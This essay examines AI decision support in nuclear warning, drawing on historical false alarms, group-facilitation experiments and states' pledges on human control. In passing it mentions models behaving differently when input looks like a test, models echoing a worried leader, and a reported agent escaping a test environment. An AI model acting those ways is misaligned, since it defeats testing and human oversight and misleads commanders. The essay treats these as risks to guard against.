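In some experiments, each member of a group holds part of the information needed for a good decision. These groups often decide badly because members discuss what they all know and leave out what only one of them knows. Israeli intelligence had a similar problem before 7 October 2023, when few people had all the evidence.

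In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a candidate for a job. Some groups had help from a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. The model did not know which candidate was best. According to the study, this help improved group decisions. Members revealed more of what they knew about the best candidate when the model addressed the whole group. They spent less time repeating what everyone had already heard when it messaged them privately. The experiment did not test the three roles separately, so the devil's advocate role may have contributed little to the improvement.

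*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a larger experiment, in which 281 groups, with 1,475 members in all, had to choose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o, acting as facilitator, got the least active members to participate more and brought out more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

Rank makes dissent harder, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) included differences in rank in its experiment. Each of its 12 groups had three senior members and one junior, and everyone knew that the seniors would later rate the junior's cooperation, which affected the junior's reward. The researchers compared discussions with and without an AI devil's advocate. This setup is much closer to a headquarters, though 12 groups are too few to settle whether the devil's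 advocate helps.

A model instructed to object will also object whether or not an attack is coming. The fact that it objects is therefore no evidence about the threat, and a leader who knows about the instruction may ignore the objection for that reason. The useful part of an objection is any specific fact that someone can check, such as that the same units held the same exercise last year, or that the neighbour's officers have not moved their families.

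The instruction also has to work whether leaders are frightened or reassured. Frightened leaders need to hear the argument that the exercise is only an exercise. In Israel before the attack, the prevailing view was that Hamas did not want to escalate, so a useful devil's advocate would have had to argue that an invasion was coming.

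## Which failures must AI decision support guard against, and what safeguards answer them?

The older warning systems and the recent experiments with language models suggest ten failures that an AI advisor could repeat. The third column of the table is partly inference, because there is no public record of an AI advisor misjudging a nuclear crisis.

| Failure | Historical case | Form it could take in an AI advisor | Safeguard |
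|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden premise in the score | The VRYAN model assumed that Soviet weakness would invite an American attack | The model predicts nuclear threats more readily for some countries, and the estimate doesn't show this | Repeat the question with the country changed, and state the premises beside the estimate |
| Indicators with innocent causes | RYaN officers reported blood drives | The model lists worrying signs without noting how often they appear in quiet years | Give each sign's frequency in quiet years, and list the signs against an attack |
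| Rewards for alarming reports | KGB headquarters praised its London station for the blood donor report | Raters or staff prefer vivid warnings, and developers or users adjust the model to suit them | Judge the model by its logged predictions, including correct reports of "nothing unusual" |
| One verdict in place of alternatives | American estimates in 1984 dismissed Soviet fear | The model gives one confident answer that another run might contradict | Run the question several times and set out each main interpretation |
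| Test data taken for live data | A simulated attack reached NORAD's screens in November 1979 | The model treats an exercise scenario in a shared folder as news | Keep tests in separate storage and in a format the live system rejects |
| Checks that share a fault | Sunlight on clouds produced all five of Petrov's missile launches | Several models agree because they use the same feed or make the same mistakes | Add a check that uses different data and a different method |
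| Automatic reactions before assessment | American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 | AI agents send alert orders while the estimate is still provisional | Give the advisor no means of sending orders |
| Deadlines that suppress doubt | The captain of the Vincennes had under four minutes | The model recommends more force as a deadline nears, and staff skip their checks | Include options that buy time, and avoid war plans that need a decision in minutes |
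| Deference and echo | Patriot crews trusted their software, and KGB headquarters believed reports it had asked for | The model agrees with a worried leader, and the staff accept its answer | Have staff record their own view first, and keep the leader's view out of the question |
| A system that outlives its purpose | RYaN ran until late 1991 | The advisor keeps producing daily threat scores because nobody has the job of stopping it | Set an expiry date, and let someone outside the programme decide on renewal |

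### Close and loose parallels

Past failures in automated threat assessment most closely resemble the risks of AI decision support when the fault lies in how data move. A model that summarises everything in a shared folder can pick up an exercise scenario, much as NORAD's display picked up a simulated attack, and the remedy doesn't depend on how the model works. The 1984 estimates are also a close parallel, because leaders who want one clear answer can get it from a model as easily as from a committee.

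The parallel between VRYAN and language models is looser for hidden premises. KGB specialists chose VRYAN's premise and weights, so a sceptic with access could in principle have examined them. A language model's developers have no such list of what its estimates assume. Staff can only look for premises by changing one detail of the question and seeing how much the answer changes. If changing the country raises an estimate from 10% to 30%, they have found a premise about that country, which may or may not be sound.

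Unlike the KGB's London officers, a model has no career to protect, but training can give it a similar bias towards alarm, as can staff who rewrite its instructions until its briefings hold a commander's interest. A headquarters tired of false alarms might instead adjust its model to play down worrying signs. Before 7 October 2023, such a model would have confirmed the prevailing Israeli view.

The evidence on deadlines is strong for people. It is weak for models because the Payne wargames that had deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In the last parallel, the AI case is almost the reverse of RYaN. RYaN's officers searched for much the same signs for years, whereas an AI programme may change its model every few months. The programme's report formats and habits could remain after the reasons for them have gone.

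### Raw data and source labels

In June 1980 Strategic Air Command could check NORAD's false reports because some sensor data reached it directly. An AI advisor needs a similar bypass that carries the original readings around the model to officers who can interpret them. If four launches appear in the model's assessment but none appear in the satellite data, the officers have a good reason to wait.

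No such quick comparison is possible in strategic warning. Suppose a model receives 4,000 reports in a day, passes on 1,000 and drops the rest. The staff can't read the other 3,000, but they can read a random sample. If the model wrongly dropped 30 of them because of a systematic fault, such as poor translation of one dialect, a sample of 100 would include at least one of those 30 about 64% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 96% of the time. Sampling is much less useful for finding a single vital report, which a sample of 300 would include only 10% of the time.

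The bypass is of little use if the staff lose the skill to read the data, as Patriot officers partly lost the skill to track aircraft. A headquarters could guard against this by holding regular exercises in which the staff work without the model.

Leaders also need to know what came from AI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Disclosure is a sensible minimum, but leaders will learn little from a notice once nearly every document has one.

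It would be more useful to label each claim with its original report, the date the report was collected, the model that summarised or translated it, and the other claims that rest on it. If a briefing mentions three reports of fuel trucks moving towards a border, the leader might see from the labels that all three came from one satellite image and amount to a single observation. With such a label, Moscow would have known in 1984 that an urgent cable from London about cruise missiles came from a newspaper.

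The model should not write its own source labels, because it could invent a source. Ordinary software can number each report on arrival and reject any claim that cites a number not on file. A person still has to check whether the report supports the claim. Labels can also get lost when an officer retypes a model's sentence into a new paper. Shanahan warns that AI output can shape broader assessments in this way without attribution.

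Intelligence agencies will object that labels could expose their agents. Labels can partly address this by showing that two items share a source without naming it. For example, "Human source, same as item 14" is enough to stop a reader from counting one agent twice.

### Separating tests and orders from advice

NORAD eventually moved its tests to a separate centre, and an AI advisor needs this separation even more. Labelling a scenario "exercise" on its first page doesn't help if the model summarises only a later page. Exercise material should be stored where the live advisor can't access it, in a format its software can't open.

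AI testers face a problem that NORAD did not, because a language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Testers therefore want realistic, unmarked scenarios, but anyone who might see the output needs to know that it is fictional. They can meet both needs by running the unmarked scenario on a separate copy of the model and having the test system label every page it outputs as fictional.

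Advice also has to stay separate from action. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) calls for "firebreaks", technical barriers that stop an AI system from causing escalation without human approval. For example, Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also bar AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets.

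The alarms of June 1980 are a reason to put the first barrier well before a launch, at any step an adversary could notice, such as starting bomber engines. The advisor could draft an order for such a step, but a person would have to send it through a system the advisor can't access.

A developer's assurance that its model will behave cannot replace this barrier. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) draws that lesson from a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The commentary adds that the breach does not prove that a language model could get into nuclear command systems.

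### Alternatives and logged predictions

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted analysts to set out each main interpretation and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Language models make some of this work easy. Staff could ask the same question ten times in different wordings, half written as if by someone who expects an attack and half as if by someone who doesn't. If the model describes an exercise seven times and an attack three times, the briefing should report the split. The split means that the model's answer is unstable and that staff should go back to the evidence, not that the chance of attack is 30%.

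Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that an algorithm may also give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. The staff should therefore write down their own estimate and options before they look at the model's. This gives them a chance to think of something the model omits, and it creates a record of when they changed their minds, which would help investigators find deference to the model later.

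A logged prediction is a forecast that the staff record before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry would include the exact question, the model's version, the probability, and the date by which the answer should be clear. Most entries would concern ordinary events, such as whether a brigade will return to barracks by the end of the month, so the staff could test the model without waiting for a war. Suppose the model gives each of 100 separate events a 20% chance. If it is well calibrated, about 20 will happen, give or take 8. If only 10 happen, its estimates are probably too high.

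At ten forecasts a week, that test takes ten weeks. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, the staff might switch models before the test is finished. They could keep running the old model alongside the new one until the new one has its own track record.

The log should also record who requested each estimate and how the headquarters responded. If estimates rise whenever a particular general asks, they may reflect the general's fears. If the headquarters raised an alert and the adversary called off an attack, a good warning would look like a false one unless the log included the alert. Even a long and accurate log can't calibrate an estimate of nuclear attack, but it can show whether the model's other estimates are exaggerated or slanted to please the person asking.

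### Fail-safe reviews

These safeguards need to be checked to make sure they work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes that every nuclear-armed country do this through fail-safe reviews. It defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

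Independent review matters because the people who run a system have reasons to defend it, as William Odom recognised after the alarms of June 1980. Reviews have to be periodic because the technology keeps changing. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI may also undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumption that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. A review team would need both model builders and nuclear operators, because the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many operators don't understand the models.

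According to the European Leadership Network commentary, such a team should examine whether existing safeguards still work once AI is in use, whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt or override the automated parts.

A team could turn these questions into trials. It could plant one false report in an exercise and count how often it comes back as apparent confirmation, or switch off the advisor halfway through and time how long the staff take to produce an assessment without it. It could pick ten sentences from last month's briefings and try to trace each one to a sensor or a human source. It could also ask who has the power to close the programme and when that person last considered doing so.

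The team first needs to find out where AI is being used. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many more networks feed into them or could do so. A review limited to the nuclear systems would miss a language model that an intelligence agency uses to summarise reports, even though its summaries might reach the President.

These reviews require no negotiation, treaty or verification, as the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* notes, so governments can hold them without waiting for their rivals. The statement's 75 signatories include a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, a former head of India's nuclear forces and a former head of Pakistan's army, according to APLN's *Group Statement*. They urged the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia,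 China, Britain and France) to endorse the idea jointly around the treaty's review conference in April 2026. The conference ended without an agreed outcome, as Kimball recounts.

A national review is easy to start because a country can conduct it in secret. A secret review may make the country's own system safer, but it gives an adversary no evidence that anything has changed.

### Where safeguards conflict

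The most serious conflict is between checking a warning and leaving time to act on it. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, and in November 1979 American officers took almost six to dismiss a false alarm. Another five-minute check would leave no time for a decision. Strategic warning usually allows hours or days, so a headquarters has time for labels, repeated runs and a second team. Tactical warning allows only a few quick checks, which crews must practise beforehand.

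Commanders can also match the number of checks to what they stand to lose. A step that is easy to reverse and that an adversary can't see needs fewer checks than an irreversible or visible one. But each added check leaves bomber crews less time to escape a real attack.

Governments can create more time by changing their war plans. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends hotlines, advance notice of exercises, and de-alerting, which means lengthening the time forces need to launch. A country confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack doesn't have to finish its checks before the missiles land. But if it has taken missiles off alert, it may hurry to return them to alert in a crisis, and its adversary may mistake this for preparation to strike. An agreed procedure for returning to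 alert would reduce that danger but not remove it.

AI could also overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis, as Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. Labels, alternatives and logs would all add to that information. A leader could receive one page with the main interpretations and the strongest evidence against each, while the staff read the rest. But that page is also a summary, and whoever writes it can leave out something important.

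Guarding against false alarms can make missed attacks more likely. If staff note that each sign often appears in years without an attack, they may explain them all away, as Israeli officers did on the night before the Hamas attack. Staff should also ask how often so many of the signs have appeared together.

### The case for AI in warning

AI could ease some of these conflicts by removing false alarms before they reach a leader. Besides filtering out false missile tracks, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and search sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest a broken instrument, according to Agahi.

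The second use suits the alarms of June 1980 very well, since a program could have flagged the erratic missile counts within seconds. Comparing signatures might have helped Petrov, but only if the system's designers had examples of sunlight reflecting off high clouds in that way, and the reflection surprised them. Software would probably have done worst in November 1979, because the test scenario was designed to resemble a mass attack.

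Even a good filter would miss some real attacks and leave mostly false alarms. Suppose one removes 90% of the false alarms that American duty officers handled in 1979 and early 1980, but also removes 1% of alarms for real attacks. Officers would then face a possible threat about once every five weeks instead of nearly twice a week. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, each alarm would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being real, up from 1 in 27,000.

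That is a large improvement, though the alarm would still almost certainly be false. Other sensors would have to catch the real attacks that the filter removed. The officers would also get only a tenth as much practice judging doubtful alarms and might trust the remaining ones too much.

Better warning could give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists this among the stabilising effects of AI that can process large volumes of satellite, radar and intelligence data. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) says instead that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement.

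If software confirms a launch in one minute instead of six, the President gains five minutes to decide only if the deadline for a decision stays the same. If planners instead use the time saved to fit in an extra option for launching before impact, the President gains no time. The Pentagon calls its aim "decision advantage", which could describe either use.

AI is least risky in tasks that don't involve judging an attack. Scharre and Depp, who see both opportunities and risks in using AI in the nuclear chain of command, mention continuing work on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Software can protect the link between a satellite and a command post without inferring an adversary's intentions.

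The Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI low priority, which should leave some time to write rules, but perhaps not much. Kimball reports that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data.

### Should planners ask AI how an enemy will react?

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that planners should use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond to each American option. He agrees that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington.

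In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among others.

The format is useful because it shows a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation that a single "most likely" forecast would leave out. But the numbers are much more precise than any available evidence could justify, since there is no set of past strikes on Chinese bases to check whether 12% should be 2% or 40%. In Payne's games, where the opponents were other models, the serious forecasting errors came when a restrained opponent suddenly escalated, which is the event Peters most wants to predict.

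Peters argues that if AI predicts an adversary's reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. The argument depends on that condition, and nobody has shown that AI meets it for nuclear crises. But human planners have not shown that they can predict these reactions either, and they rarely put a number on their guesses. The fair test is to log forecasts from both on the same conventional questions, such as how a navy will respond to a patrol. If a model forecasts better than the planners, its forecasts on harder questions would be worth considering, though its percentages for nuclear use would still be guesses.

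### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Main statements | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 policy review and joint paper; report of May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
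| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; all relevant weapons systems |
| Russia | Comment to the UN, December 2024; report to the 2026 NPT conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
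| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the UN; endorsement of a 2024 summit document | Decisions on nuclear use, and the actions critical to informing them |

At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement contains no definitions, inspections or penalties. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step and describe progress among nuclear-armed states since 2024 as modest.

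Section 1638 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Its provision on human control is narrower than the 2022 pledge's because it covers carrying out the decision but not the information behind it.

In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration kept the broader wording, promising a human "in the loop" in all cases, for both informing and executing the decision. Russia called the human role "an immutable constant" in its own report that year, as quoted by Kimball. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly had urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI would never start a decision on nuclear use by itself. The Nobel laureates went further in July 2026, calling for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI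 into nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

There were repeated promises and new proposals in 2026, but little sign of rules for putting them into practice. As of July, the Arms Control Association had found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle.

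### When AI shapes the assessment

Suppose a language model's one-page summary of thousands of reports wrongly indicates that an attack is likely. An officer hands the page to the President, who orders a launch. The launch would satisfy the Biden-Xi text and the human-control passage of the American law, because a human made the decision and humans carried it out.

The word "informing" in the American, British and French pledges should cover this case, but what it requires is unclear. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. An intelligence summary has no target to authorise, and a government could claim that the officer who passed it on was the human in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that key terms such as "meaningful human control" still lack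 clear definitions. Russia opposes that phrase in international agreements for the same reason.

The leader may not know that AI played a part. Shanahan thinks this is a particular danger with systems outside nuclear command, such as conventional sensors and decision-support tools, which people may not think of as nuclear. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had already found that none of the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI adequately addressed decision support.

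A pledge that covered the assessment would have to specify what the human must be able to do. The European Leadership Network commentary offers a reasonable minimum. Decision-makers should know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard them. Neither an officer who only forwards a summary nor a President with four minutes and no other source would meet this standard.

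Other governments could not easily check compliance. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a general read the original reports. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that agreements to restrict AI would be hard to verify and recommends managing the risks through limits that states impose on themselves. Kimball also proposes that states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Such reports might reveal careless practice, but a state could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

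### Why a state might automate its threats

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states are unlikely ever to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, which is what the pledges forbid, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. On this view, governments have put most of their effort into preventing the least likely danger.

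*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives a reason to keep the ban on automatic launch. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably bring destruction on the country that made it. A computer does not fear retaliation unless its programmers build in some equivalent. A leader who hands control to a computer might therefore make the threat more believable, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

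Schwartz and Horowitz ran an experiment with British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. They randomly varied the warning, which was either vague, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. The researchers found some evidence in all three samples that automation added to this effect, but call it "somewhat inconsistent".

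*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article by the same authors for a wider audience, states more firmly than the original paper that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The original wording is safer to rely on. Participants were also told that the system was automated, whereas a real government would have to convince a suspicious adversary of this.

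Automation had drawbacks for the country making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made members of the public see that country as more dangerous and support higher military spending. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely under automation than under human control, although the Members of Parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they want governments to prepare for an adversary that builds one.

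The closest precedent for a fully automated threat is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. It was meant for retaliation and still left the last step to a person. A fully automated threat against NATO would need a machine to decide whether NATO had done what the threat was meant to deter. That decision is itself a threat assessment, and no officer would be there to question it.
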